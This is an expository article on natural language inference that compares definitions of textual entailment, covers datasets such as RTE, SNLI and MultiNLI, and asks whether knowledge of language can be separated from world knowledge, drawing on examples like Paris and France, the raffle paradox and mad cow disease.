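# Background knowledge and language understanding in natural language inference

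## The inference task and three ways to get it right

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one piece of text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A person or computer system picks one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. Computational linguists have compared systems on versions of this task since the 1990s, and for much of that time they took a good score as a sign that a system understands what it reads. Whether they were right depends on how the system chooses its labels, particularly how much it relies on the premise and how much on what it already knew.

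### The task and its labels

Sentence pairs from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrate the labels. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The entailment does not hold in reverse, because men who are playing a sport need not be playing soccer. "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" contradicts "The man is sleeping". "An older and younger man smiling" is neutral towards a hypothesis in which two men laugh at cats on the floor, since there are no cats in the premise, but it does not rule them out.

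Labeling even these plain sentences takes more than grammar. A reader must know that soccer is a sport to label the soccer pair, and must assume that both sentences describe the same man at the same moment to label the uniform pair. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), which takes its examples from the same corpus, describes the labels as depending on both word meanings and real-world knowledge.

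Three families of labelled pairs are common in this literature. The Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, whose first round is documented in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), set the modern form of the task with pairs from practical uses such as question answering and machine translation. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the source of the soccer and uniform pairs, holds 570,152 pairs, most of them built on photo captions. Online workers read a caption without seeing the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). It extends the method to ten genres of written and spoken English,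 including telephone conversations and travel guides, and holds about 433,000 pairs. Workers on both corpora were told to use the given line "and what you know about the world". The labels therefore drew from the start on background knowledge, meaning whatever a reader knows before reading the premise.

The first RTE challenge had only two labels, true and false. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), the fourth challenge introduced the three-way version in 2008, and SNLI and MultiNLI made it standard. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) describes an earlier three-way dataset, FraCaS, which has about 350 problems that linguists wrote by hand in the 1990s, with the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know". Older papers write "text" where newer ones write "premise",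 and many authors use NLI and RTE as names for the same task.

Many of the first systems that researchers tried on SNLI were classifiers, programs that learned the task from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. Developers instead train a large language model on an enormous body of text, split into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage needs no entailment labels. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns how people use words. It also learns many facts, because text that mentions Paris, for example, tends to place it in France.

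Researchers give such a model an inference question as text. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave the premise and the hypothesis, listed entailment, neutral and contradiction as options A, B and C, and left a space for the answer. They counted the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Their models, from the Llama and Mistral families of that period, mostly did poorly with no worked examples and much better with one, so some of the early low scores reflect unfamiliarity with the format. A model further trained as an assistant can reply in words. In both cases the researcher gets a label, which does not by itself show how the model reached it.

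### Inference as a test of understanding

The link between inference and understanding comes from the study of meaning and is older than all of these datasets. The logician Richard Montague believed that one mathematical theory could cover both English and the artificial languages of logic. In a footnote to *Universal grammar* (1970), he gave semantics two basic things to characterise, what makes a sentence true under a given interpretation and entailment. A theory that settles in which situations each sentence is true also settles which sentences follow from which, because one sentence entails another when the second is true in every situation where the first is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives the example "John walks and sings". The people who walk and sing are the overlap between the set of walkers and the set of singers. Everyone in the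 overlap is a walker, so the sentence entails "John walks".

In 2003 Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues at the research centre PARC proposed using this piece of theory to evaluate computer systems. In *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, they called detecting entailment and contradiction a "minimal, necessary criterion" for understanding language. Their example is a pair of sentences about a bombing in Najaf, one stating that no civilians were killed and the other that two civilians died. A reader who misses the conflict cannot have understood both sentences.

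They said that passing such a test is not enough. In their view, understanding a text requires knowing what the world would have to be like for the text to be true, and knowing where the text agrees or disagrees with other texts. An inference test directly measures only the second ability. They also considered whether success might be only a symptom of understanding, as spots are a symptom of measles. A doctor who judged cures by the spots alone could be fooled by a patient who had bleached them. They replied that drawing inferences intuitively seems to be part of understanding, and that logic connects deriving one sentence from another with relating both to models of the world. The argument from logic suits a system like theirs, which parsed both texts and compared the resulting representations, but it gives much less assurance about a system that can produce the right label without using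 the premise.

Inference also seemed to offer a practical advantage, a cleaner measure of language understanding. A dialogue system may succeed because it understands language or because it has a good model of the task, and Condoravdi and colleagues observed that a sufficiently constraining task model can make up for many deficiencies in language processing. Williams and colleagues similarly argued that translation and dialogue require success at other hard machine-learning problems, whereas NLI requires little beyond a good representation of sentence meaning.

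The early authors knew that world knowledge was the weak point in this argument. Zaenen and colleagues wrote in 2005, as quoted by Poliak, that nobody should blame a language system for lacking facts about the world, but that a system which fails at textual inferences has no claim to understanding language. That division is reasonable if one can separate world knowledge from language understanding in practice. Condoravdi and colleagues doubted that test-writers could. Drawing on the experience of FraCaS, they reported that it is extraordinarily hard to construct examples in which the inference does not depend on world knowledge at all.

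### Three pairs about Rosa

Three constructed pairs show the different parts that knowledge can play. Rosa is an invented person about whom the reader knows nothing else.

| Premise | Hypothesis | What supports the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa was in France on Monday and Tuesday. | Rosa was in France on Monday. | The words of the premise |
| Rosa was in Paris on Monday. | Rosa was in France on Monday. | The premise together with the fact that Paris is in France |
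| Rosa likes Paris. | Paris is in France. | The fact that Paris is in France, with no help from the premise |

A reader who has never heard of France can still infer "Monday" from "Monday and Tuesday", and the inference would work equally well with an invented country. This is strict entailment, in which the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. A possible situation is a way the world might have been, with the meanings of the words held fixed. As Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain, a name such as "Tom" refers to the same individual in every possible world and "smoker" expresses the same concept, although different people may smoke in different worlds.

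Inference from the words alone can be harder than dropping a day of the week. Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, studied verbs that settle whether the clause after them is true. "Ed forgot to close the door" entails that he did not close it, and "Ed did not forget to close the door" conveys that he did. The pattern changes with "Ed forgot that the door was closed", because the door was closed whether or not he forgot it. Handling these cases correctly requires intricate knowledge of English, which no amount of information about Ed or doors would replace.

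The Paris pair does not meet the strict definition of entailment. Borders move, so one can describe without contradiction a situation in which Rosa spends Monday in Paris while Paris belongs to some other country. To get from Paris to France, the reader needs a linking fact, a piece of background knowledge that yields the hypothesis only when combined with the premise. The premise (P) and the fact (K) together strictly entail the hypothesis (H), but neither entails it alone. The location of Paris is not by itself evidence of where Rosa was, and a reader who does not know that location may understand the sentence about Rosa perfectly and still be unable to answer. Condoravdi and colleagues describe the same structure in a case from botany. Someone who does not know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant will not see that an instruction to uproot belladonna is an instruction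 to uproot deadly nightshade. They regard this as arguably a gap in botanical knowledge rather than in language understanding.

In the last pair, the hypothesis "Paris is in France" is true, and nearly every adult reader would have agreed with it before hearing of Rosa. Prior belief, written Pr(H), is how likely a reader or model takes the hypothesis to be before reading the premise. For "Paris is in France" it is close to 1, and learning that Rosa likes the city doesn't change it, so Pr(H given P) equals Pr(H). A stranger to Rosa has no particular reason to believe the hypothesis "Rosa was in France on Monday", but either of the premises about her whereabouts makes it almost certain.

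Under strict entailment the correct label for the last pair is "neutral", so a system that answers "entailment" because it remembers where Paris is has made a mistake. Relying on memory will often produce the correct answer, however. Suppose the premise is "Paris and Lyon are in France" and the hypothesis is again "Paris is in France". The hypothesis now follows from the premise, but the system can label the pair correctly without reading the premise. Experiments have found language models answering from memory in this way, a tendency called attestation bias. Detecting it requires changing the premise while keeping the hypothesis, or replacing Paris and France with unfamiliar names, and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

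Pairs from real tests can be just as ambiguous. PASCAL's 2005 proceedings illustrate entailment in question answering with a sentence about the politician Chrétien visiting Peugeot's newly renovated car factory. They treat this sentence as entailing "Peugeot manufactures cars". A reader could infer this from the mention of the factory, but someone who has owned a Peugeot could agree without reading the sentence, and both would receive the same mark.

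The definition of entailment makes it hard to accept linking facts while ruling out answers from prior belief. Montague defined entailment relative to a class of models, where a model specifies what the expressions of the language stand for and which sentences are true. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every model of the class in which the first is true. If the class includes models in which Paris lies outside France, only the "Monday and Tuesday" pair is an entailment. Restricting the class to models that agree with actual geography admits the inference from Paris to France. But "Paris is in France" is then true in every remaining model, including every one in which Rosa likes Paris, so the last pair, which is answered from prior belief, also becomes an entailment.

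The looser definition behind the RTE challenges does not refer to models. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) gives as standard the definition that a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The example of the journey from Paris to France clearly meets this definition. The example about Rosa's tastes is harder to classify, because a typical reader would certainly agree that Paris is in France, but it is unclear whether agreeing with something one already knew counts as inferring it.

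A system can arrive at "entailment" from the words alone, from the words plus a linking fact, or from prior belief, and a test score counts all three the same. The question is which of these shows understanding of language, and whether the answer depends on the definition of "entails".

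## How entailment has been defined

The strict definition and the typical-reader definition give different labels even for a pair as simple as Paris and France, and there are several other candidate definitions. The choice matters because dataset organisers turn a definition into instructions for annotators, and developers then train and score systems on the resulting labels. An annotator who follows a faulty definition exactly will produce labels that even the organisers regard as wrong.

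Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, tested candidate definitions the way philosophers usually do, by looking for a pair of sentences on which each one plainly gives the wrong answer. They judged what was plainly wrong partly by intuition and partly by usefulness. Someone who asks a search engine a question wants a text that answers it, so a premise that would not help a person asking about the hypothesis probably should not count as entailing it.

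### Definitions borrowed from logic

The weakest candidate is material implication, written P → H, which is false only when P is true and H is false. If this were entailment, any premise would entail every true hypothesis, so "Albany is the capital of New York" would entail "Austin is the capital of Texas". A false premise, such as "Oswego is the capital of New York", would entail every hypothesis, including both "Austin is the capital of Texas" and "El Paso is the capital of Texas".

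Strict implication, the strict entailment of the Rosa examples, requires that P → H hold in every possible situation. This solves the problem with the state capitals, because American history could have gone differently and left Albany as a capital but not Austin. Tautologies, sentences that are true in every possible situation, are still a problem. For example, "Oswego is the capital of New York" strictly implies "El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas," because the second sentence is never false. A premise that contradicts itself likewise strictly implies every hypothesis, because the premise is never true. Korman and colleagues point out that a theorem prover built to this definition would report that every tautology in a collection of documents follows from every other text in it.

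An obvious fix is to require that the derivation use the premise. In relevance logic, roughly, premises relevantly imply a conclusion if they strictly imply it and the derivation uses all of them. The tautology about El Paso needs no premise, so it no longer follows from the sentence about Oswego. The same requirement would stop "Paris is in France" from following from "Rosa likes Paris", even when the facts of geography are held fixed.

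Relevant implication still counts too much as entailment, however "making use of" a premise is defined. The standard axioms of set theory relevantly imply the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which states that every non-prime integer above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. But a page listing the axioms would not answer someone who asked a search engine whether the theorem is true. Under this definition, the axioms also entail theorems that nobody has proved yet and any that are too hard for humans to prove.

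In each of these bad pairs, a reader could believe the premise without believing the hypothesis. That suggests defining entailment as an implication between beliefs, so that P entails H if nobody could possibly believe P without also believing H. The set theory example is no longer a problem, since plenty of people accept the axioms and have no view about the theorem. However, the definition fails on a very ordinary pair:

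- Premise: There are Algerians in Paris.
- Hypothesis: There are Algerians in France.

Korman and colleagues regard this as a genuine textual entailment, and the RTE organisers would agree. Yet someone who thinks Paris is in Italy can believe the premise and reject the hypothesis. The definition also fails to exclude some unrelated pairs. It is plausibly impossible to believe that something is green and nothing is green. If so, nobody can believe this contradiction without also believing that El Paso is the capital of Texas, so under the definition the contradiction entails the claim about El Paso.

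Requiring both the belief condition and relevance still excludes the Algerians example, and it is also too permissive. Suppose the premise is the axioms plus "something is green and nothing is green", and the hypothesis is the difficult theorem plus the same contradiction. The premise relevantly implies the hypothesis, because the axioms imply the theorem and the contradiction implies itself. The belief condition holds trivially, because nobody can believe the premise. The pair therefore passes both tests, even though an ordinary reader still couldn't infer the theorem from the axioms.

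### The typical reader

In the first RTE challenge, the PASCAL organisers counted a pair as an entailment if the meaning of the hypothesis "can be inferred from the meaning" of the text, as people would typically interpret it. They called this definition "somewhat informal" and intended it as a working criterion for annotators. They wrote that relating it to formal theories of entailment was beyond the scope of the challenge.

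Korman and colleagues object that "can" is too weak, because a reader with enough time and talent can infer the theorem from the axioms, and a confused reader can infer "Tom is from Italy" from "Tom is from Paris". The second example is a little unfair, since the organisers surely meant correct inferences. The first is still a problem, because the theorem can be inferred correctly.

The version that became standard replaces "can" with "would", so that a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. Korman and colleagues take this definition from *Recognizing textual entailment* (Dagan, Dolan and colleagues, 2009), which describes the aim as deciding whether one text "can be plausibly inferred" from another. The NIST guidelines discussed earlier give the same definition and add that it assumes an ordinary understanding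 of language and ordinary background knowledge.

This definition handles most of the earlier cases. Someone who reads that Oswego is the capital of New York would not infer that El Paso is the capital of Texas, and someone who reads a list of axioms would not infer the theorem, so neither pair is an entailment. The pair about the Algerians is an entailment because most readers know where Paris is. Another entailment comes from the first RTE dataset. The premise describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state, and the hypothesis is that its national language is Arabic. The premise does not strictly imply the hypothesis, since an Arab state might have no national language, but readers know that countries typically have one. The definition also covers things that a writer suggests without stating.

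Korman and colleagues then raise four problems, each of which leads them to change the wording.

The first problem with the standard definition is that it admits irrelevant trivialities. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could correctly infer "I am reading something right now", but the sentence doesn't support that inference. The reader draws it from the act of reading. Korman and colleagues therefore require that the reader infer the hypothesis *from* the premise. The word "from" is also needed to exclude the tautology about El Paso. Korman and colleagues think the standard definition already excludes it, but this is not obvious, because a reader who considered the tautology would certainly agree that it is true.

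Defining entailment as what a reader would infer "from the premise" is still too loose, because a reader can also draw inferences from the premise's wording. For example, a typical reader of "All your base are belong to us", a garbled line from a video game, will infer that its author is not a native English speaker. That inference comes from the grammar, not from the claim about who owns the bases. Entailment therefore has to hold between propositions, the things that the two sentences state. This also deals with pronouns. "Angela Merkel is the Chancellor of Germany" entails "She is a German politician" only where the context makes it clear that "she" is Merkel.

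Another problem is that readers overlook some entailments. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. Hardly anyone would infer this, because most people have never heard of the condition. Korman and colleagues conclude that the definition should depend on what readers would be *justified* in inferring. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a smaller change would also work here. The definition could refer to a person who reads both the premise and the hypothesis, as annotators already do. Nearly everyone would draw the inference if shown the hypothesis with its gloss, "the extreme fear of bathing". The bath example therefore does not by itself establish that entailment involves justification. A better reason to include justification is that typical readers make mistakes, and a definition based on what they *would* infer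 turns a sufficiently common mistake into an entailment.

The last problem involves a raffle. Readers of "John entered a million-ticket raffle" would infer that John lost, because that is overwhelmingly likely. Korman and colleagues say that the premise nevertheless does not entail "John lost the raffle", because it leaves open who won. They attribute the problem to the words "most probably" in the definition and remove them.

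### Justified inference

After these changes, a premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would typically be justified in inferring what the hypothesis states from what the premise states. Korman and colleagues use "justified" to mean roughly that the inference is reasonable given everything the person knows, including what they know about both statements.

The definition refers to inferring rather than believing, and the difference matters. "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese", and a reader who knows what the moon is made of can make this inference without believing either sentence. People reason this way whenever they assume something for the sake of argument and show that it leads to an absurdity. In another example, a zealous pacifist holds that killing is always wrong, notices that it would then be wrong to kill a life-threatening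 tapeworm, and gives up the principle. The pacifist's inference is justified, but it would be unreasonable to believe its conclusion. If entailment required justified belief in the hypothesis, neither pair would qualify, and a false premise could hardly entail anything. A reader who labels the cheese pair "contradiction" because the moon is made of rock has judged the hypothesis against facts about the moon instead of against the premise.

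Similarly, suppose the transcript of a witness's statement places the witness and a suspect at a friend's house at 7:30 pm, and later places them both at a gym at 7:30 pm on the same day. A sensible reader will not believe the first claim, but the transcript still entails it, and a lawyer searching the transcript for claims about the friend's house needs to find it. A sarcastic remark, however, does not entail its literal meaning, because the writer is not claiming that it is true. "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible, unless the text has just explained that he was late to a meeting because he had yet again forgotten his alarm.

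Korman and colleagues conclude that textual entailment is nonmonotonic, which means that adding to a premise can remove an entailment. Under strict implication, by contrast, whatever follows from P also follows from P together with anything else. The bath example illustrates nonmonotonicity better than the sarcasm example, where the added sentence changes what the original one means. If the premise adds that Charles could bear the water only because his doctor had sedated him, the first sentence keeps its meaning, but readers may no longer infer that he has no fear of bathing.

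Entailment in this sense is also not transitive. A proof of the fundamental theorem of arithmetic can be written in steps so small that each line obviously follows from the one before. Each line then textually entails the next, but the axioms do not textually entail the theorem. Korman and colleagues argue that the existence of the proof does not change this, because a justification can exist without a particular person having it. If every news channel has reported a guilty verdict, there are excellent grounds for believing it, but someone who hasn't seen the news does not have those grounds. Similarly, a typical reader of the axioms does not have the proof.

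What readers are justified in inferring depends on what they already know, and different readers know different things. Two pairs bring this out:

- "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" and "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green".
- "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" and "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand".

Most people do not know that the name and the formula refer to the same compound, and most have never heard of Tauranga, a large city in New Zealand. Neither pair is an entailment if the judge is a typical person. But a chemist searching a research database for the formula would want to find the sentence that uses the name. A New Zealander searching the *New Zealand Herald*'s archive to find out whether Rudd is from New Zealand would be happy with the sentence about Tauranga. Someone who knew no chemistry or had never heard of the city would find those results useless.

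Korman and colleagues therefore add a group of readers to the definition. A premise entails a hypothesis *relative to a group G* if a member of G who reads the premise would typically be justified in inferring the hypothesis from it. The pair about ferrous sulfate is an entailment for chemists but not for people in general. Likewise, in the example from the previous section, the instruction about belladonna entails the one about deadly nightshade for botanists but not for a reader who knows only one of the names.

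A label of "entailment" or "neutral" is then incomplete until someone specifies which readers it applies to. Korman and colleagues do not expect this to disrupt the RTE project, because annotators already differ in background and developers can vary the facts available to a program. They mention a 2005 theorem prover that took its geography from the CIA's factbook. Varying the facts is practical when a program stores them in a separate file. A large language model, however, acquires facts about Tauranga and ferrous sulfate in the same training that teaches it English, and that training may cover more than is known by any group an annotator might belong to. If the model labels the ferrous sulfate pair "entailment" and an annotator with no chemistry labels it "neutral", each label is correct for readers with different background knowledge.

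### The raffle ticket

The verdict on the raffle conflicts with the instructions for the first RTE dataset. The PASCAL organisers told annotators to mark a pair as true when the inference was "very probable (but not completely certain)". In their example, the text reports that a shootout at the Guadalajara airport in May 1993 killed Cardinal Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. In theory he could have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994, but the organisers still marked the pair as true. If John held one ticket out of a million, the chance that he lost is 0.999999, which is probably higher than the chance that a news report has the year of a death right. An annotator who followed the instruction literally would have to mark the raffle pair as true too.

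Read literally, a definition that requires only high probability allows a premise to entail hypotheses that together contradict it. Suppose annotators label a hypothesis as entailed whenever its probability, given the premise, is at least some threshold *t* below 1. In a fair raffle with *n* tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 1 − 1/*n* of having lost. If *n* is at least 1/(1 − *t*), which is 100 for a threshold of 0.99, the premise entails, for each ticket, that it lost. Together these hypotheses mean that every ticket lost, which contradicts the premise that one of them won.

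Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, describes it as a conflict between two attractive ideas. One is that the odds alone can justify the belief that a particular ticket lost. The other, known as closure, is that people can justifiably believe whatever follows deductively from things they justifiably believe. Smith gives up the first idea, which is the option Korman and colleagues need. But he reports that many philosophers take the paradox as an argument against closure and still treat lottery beliefs as justified. On their view, a reader is justified in inferring that John lost, so the raffle is an entailment under Korman and colleagues' definition, which was designed to exclude it.

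Korman and colleagues argue that someone wins the raffle and there is no good reason to think it isn't John. A philosopher who disagrees would answer that odds of a million to one are a very good reason. Removing "most probably" from the definition therefore doesn't settle the case, because the two sides would then disagree about what counts as "justified".

One can support their verdict without also rejecting the cardinal pair. *Justification knowledge and normality* (2020) explains Smith's account, on which what matters is whether an exception would need explaining. If John's ticket wins, nothing needs explaining, since some ticket had to win. If a reliable witness turns out to be wrong, there must be a reason, such as poor light or a similar-looking person nearby. Applied to the RTE pair, this account gives the result the organisers wanted. If the cardinal had died in 1994, the report's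 description of the shootout would need explaining. It would also need explaining if Charles were terrified of the bath he was enjoying.

In Smith's sense, Tim may normally be home by six even if he is not home by then particularly often, provided that something such as a breakdown or a late meeting explains each exception. The account could therefore count an inference about Tim as an entailment while excluding the far safer inference that John lost the raffle. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the labels are for. Someone who wants to know whether John lost would not accept "he entered a million-ticket raffle" as an answer, which favours Korman and colleagues by their own test of usefulness. But that information would be enough for someone deciding whether to lend John money on the strength of his ticket. Their verdict seems right for question answering, but it rests on a disputed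 theory of justification, and annotators who have only the RTE instructions would have good grounds for labelling the inference about John an entailment.

### Definite truth, likely truth and majority vote

The instructions for SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large crowdsourced datasets, seem much stricter than those for RTE. Workers had to write a sentence that was *definitely* true or correct, and by that standard "John lost the raffle" is neutral. Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh (2022), in *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*, doubt that the resulting pairs meet this standard. They distinguish deductively valid inferences, in which the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false, from defeasible ones, in which the premise gives good grounds for the hypothesis but more information could overturn it. "The streets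 are wet" supports "It has rained" only defeasibly, because a street-cleaning crew may have wet them.

MultiNLI's instructions read like a request for deductive inferences, but its creators took premises from many kinds of real speech and writing with very little filtering. Some premises are questions, including one in which a speaker asks about "any matching programs". A question is neither true nor false, so it can't strictly entail anything. In another pair, labeled a contradiction, the premise is a speaker's reminder that he has always said he has no proofs, and the hypothesis is "I've always had the proof that he did it". Gubelmann and colleagues point out that the speaker may have been lying, in which case the two sentences could both be true. They conclude that MultiNLI is mostly about defeasible reasoning, even though its instructions use the word "definitely". These two examples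 show that the instructions did not guarantee strict entailments, but they are too few to establish what most of the 433,000 pairs are like.

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) kept "definitely correct" as the test for entailment but divided the label into explicit and implied entailment. An explicit entailment follows from the meanings of the words and the grammar of the text. An implied entailment takes a further step, which may involve logic, world knowledge, figurative language or an understanding of conversation. The example of the Algerians in Paris would be an implied entailment. In one of the paper's own examples, Alex has forgotten to bring a bag to the grocery store and angrily tells the cashier that he needs to buy one. The text explicitly entails that he needs to buy a bag and implicitly entails that the store does not provide free ones.

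Havaldar and colleagues then trained a language model, T5-XXL, on existing datasets and tested it on their new pairs. After training on MultiNLI, the model recognised 96.5% of the explicit entailments but only 52.8% of the implied ones. With SNLI, the figures were 94.3% and 50.0%. They interpret the gap as a failure to understand implication, which may well explain some of it. But a strict reader could reasonably label the hypothesis about free bags "neutral", since the store might give them away with large orders. A model that learned a stricter standard from its training labels would be marked wrong here for applying it consistently.

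Arkoudas and Batzoglou's classification of these notions makes the disagreement easier to see. In *formal* entailment, only the form of the sentences matters. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall", and the same would be true with any other two adjectives. *Semantic* entailment, which is another name for strict entailment, also depends on what the words mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight", but the inference does not hold for every pair of adjectives. They avoid the common textbook explanation that the premise makes the hypothesis "certain", because certainty is a state of mind and entailment in this sense is a relation between sentences.

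Arkoudas and Batzoglou observe that dataset builders in practice use neither notion and instead ask annotators what follows, then record what typical annotators perceive. They call this "entailment by democracy" and consider it reasonable for studying how people use language, but object that it provides no standard by which a popular inference could be wrong. Psychologists have documented many reasoning errors that most people make, including experts, and a dataset labelled by vote may record such errors as correct answers. A model could then earn a high score by reproducing them.

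In a constructed pair that illustrates the objection, the premise is "If Rosa is in Paris, she is in France. Rosa is in France", and the hypothesis is "Rosa is in Paris". The hypothesis does not follow, because Rosa could be in Lyon. If most annotators accepted it, the pair would be an entailment by majority vote and under the standard RTE definition, which refers to what typical readers would infer. It would not be an entailment under Korman and colleagues' definition, because the readers would not be justified in inferring the hypothesis. This argument does not depend on one's view of raffles, and it is the strongest one for including justification in the definition.

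Supporters of the RTE approach were selective about whose judgments should count. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote Christopher Manning, who proposed in 2006 that the judges be people who are "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", but not "semanticists or similar academics". Careful judges will make fewer mistakes, but they will still make the ones that careful people tend to make, and the proposal deliberately excludes the specialists most likely to notice them. Korman and colleagues' definition has a similar weakness in practice. Organisers of a dataset can ask annotators what a reader would be justified in inferring, but the label will still record what the annotators *think* is justified.

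Some critics would reserve the word "entailment" for the strict relation. Poliak reports that Manning considered it the wrong name for the RTE task, and that Zaenen and colleagues preferred "textual inference" because the pairs often depend on world knowledge and on what speakers merely suggest. Poliak would choose "Recognizing Textual Inference" if the field were starting again.

One can also keep the strict definition and write out what the premise leaves unsaid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of a school problem that asks for the area of a rectangular field. The answer, 138, does not formally follow from the text, which never defines a rectangle or gives the formula for its area. The student still reasons deductively, by supplying the missing premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou mention philosophers who treat all apparently looser inferences this way, but do not commit to that position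 themselves. The example of the Algerians in Paris is easy to handle, since the only missing premise is that Paris is in France. For the wet streets, one would have to add something like "nothing but rain has wet these streets", which a reader may have no right to assume. Someone must still decide which facts a reader may add.

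## Whether knowledge of words can be separated from knowledge of the world

One way to decide which facts a reader may add is to allow only what a person knows by knowing the language. A test built on that rule would measure understanding without also measuring general knowledge. But the rule works only if someone can tell knowledge of the language from knowledge of the world. "Bill murdered John, therefore Bill killed John" seems to depend on what "murdered" means, and "Rosa was in Paris, therefore she was in France" seems to depend on where Paris is. Linguists and philosophers have found this difference hard to state, even though it looks obvious.

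### What a writer is committed to

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, tried to define the boundary between linguistic knowledge and world knowledge for the first RTE challenge. They praised the organisers for wanting to test language separately from world knowledge, but thought that nobody had specified what counts as linguistic knowledge. Their own account starts from the writer's commitments. The wording of "The earth is flat" doesn't show that it is false, so they assumed a trustworthy writer and asked what else her text commits her to.

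Some of these commitments are entailments, which come from what the text asserts. If Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was in Baghdad on Sunday night. "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John", and a program could infer this from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific and lists murder as a kind of killing. Looking up words is not enough, however, because negation reverses the direction of the entailment. "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", but not the reverse, since Bill may have killed John without murdering him. The choice of adjective also matters, since a clever spy is a spy but an alleged spy may not be.

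Conventional implicatures are commitments that a word or construction carries beyond the main assertion. "Kerry realized that Bush was right" commits the writer to Bush's being right, and so does "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right". Zaenen and colleagues count what many linguists call presuppositions as conventional implicatures. Newspapers often supply background in this way. A report that Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to the Russians, could face the death penalty is mainly about the penalty, but it also commits the reporter to the claim that he sold the secrets. Such commitments depend heavily on wording. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the writer to Ames's success, whereas "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not.

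Conversational implicatures rest on the expectation that a cooperative writer says as much as she knows. If Sue says that she has four children, people conclude that she has no more than four. Similarly, "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were. The writer can cancel that suggestion without contradicting herself by adding that she fears all of them are dead. But adding "but Bill didn't kill him" to "Bill murdered John" produces a contradiction, so cancellation is a practical way to distinguish a conversational implicature from an entailment.

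Under the strict definition, conversational implicatures would all be neutral, but Zaenen and colleagues wanted to include the common ones in a test of isolated sentences, unless the sentence itself cancels them. They left out those that need a special context, such as a letter of recommendation that praises a candidate's handwriting but does not mention his intellect.

Linguists and philosophers also disagree about how much of this is knowledge of language. The philosopher Paul Grice, who introduced conversational implicature, explained it through general reasoning about cooperative speakers. Lepore and Stone, in *The Breadth of Semantics*, argue that speakers' knowledge of meaning extends well beyond what semantics has traditionally covered. If they are right, some inferences that Grice attributed to reasoning about people may come from knowing the language.

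Zaenen and colleagues could not keep world knowledge out of the test entirely. Readers need to know that Tuesday follows Monday, and it is not clear whether that is a fact about English or about the calendar. Zaenen and colleagues also thought it pointless to exclude facts that are "commonly available and static", such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. Their scheme therefore accepts the inference from "in Paris" to "in France" as well as the one from "murdered" to "killed", but attributes only the inference about murder to the language of the text.

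### Mad cow disease and Nirvana

They complained that the labels in the RTE data took world knowledge into account for some pairs but not for others. In one pair, the premise reports the death of a farmer who had been in contact with cows suffering from "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease". The hypothesis is that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease, and the label is "true". The premise does not spell out the abbreviation, which can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination. To choose the right meaning, a reader has to know that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is a disease.

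In the other pair, the premise quotes Kurt Cobain, the leader of Nirvana, "giving meaning to his 'Teen Spirit' coda". The hypothesis is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana, and the label is "false". Zaenen and colleagues asked why annotators could know what BSE stands for but not that people often shorten the song's title to "Teen Spirit".

The two labels are hard to reconcile because the typical-reader definition sets no limit on how many facts a reader may use. An organiser might argue that the BSE premise already identifies BSE with mad cow disease, so the reader only has to expand an abbreviation, while the Cobain pair requires the reader to recognise a song title, connect a coda to a song and attribute the singer's song to his band. But these steps are easy for anyone who knows the band.

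Zaenen and colleagues thought some other labels were wrong or required specialist knowledge. In one pair, "Hippos do come into conflict with people quite often" is labeled as entailing that hippos attack humans, although not every conflict is an attack. In another, the text describes a lawsuit by women who say Wal-Mart kept them out of management, and the hypothesis is "Wal-Mart is sued for sexual discrimination". Zaenen and colleagues thought this inference required legal knowledge, such as how sexual discrimination differs from sexual harassment.

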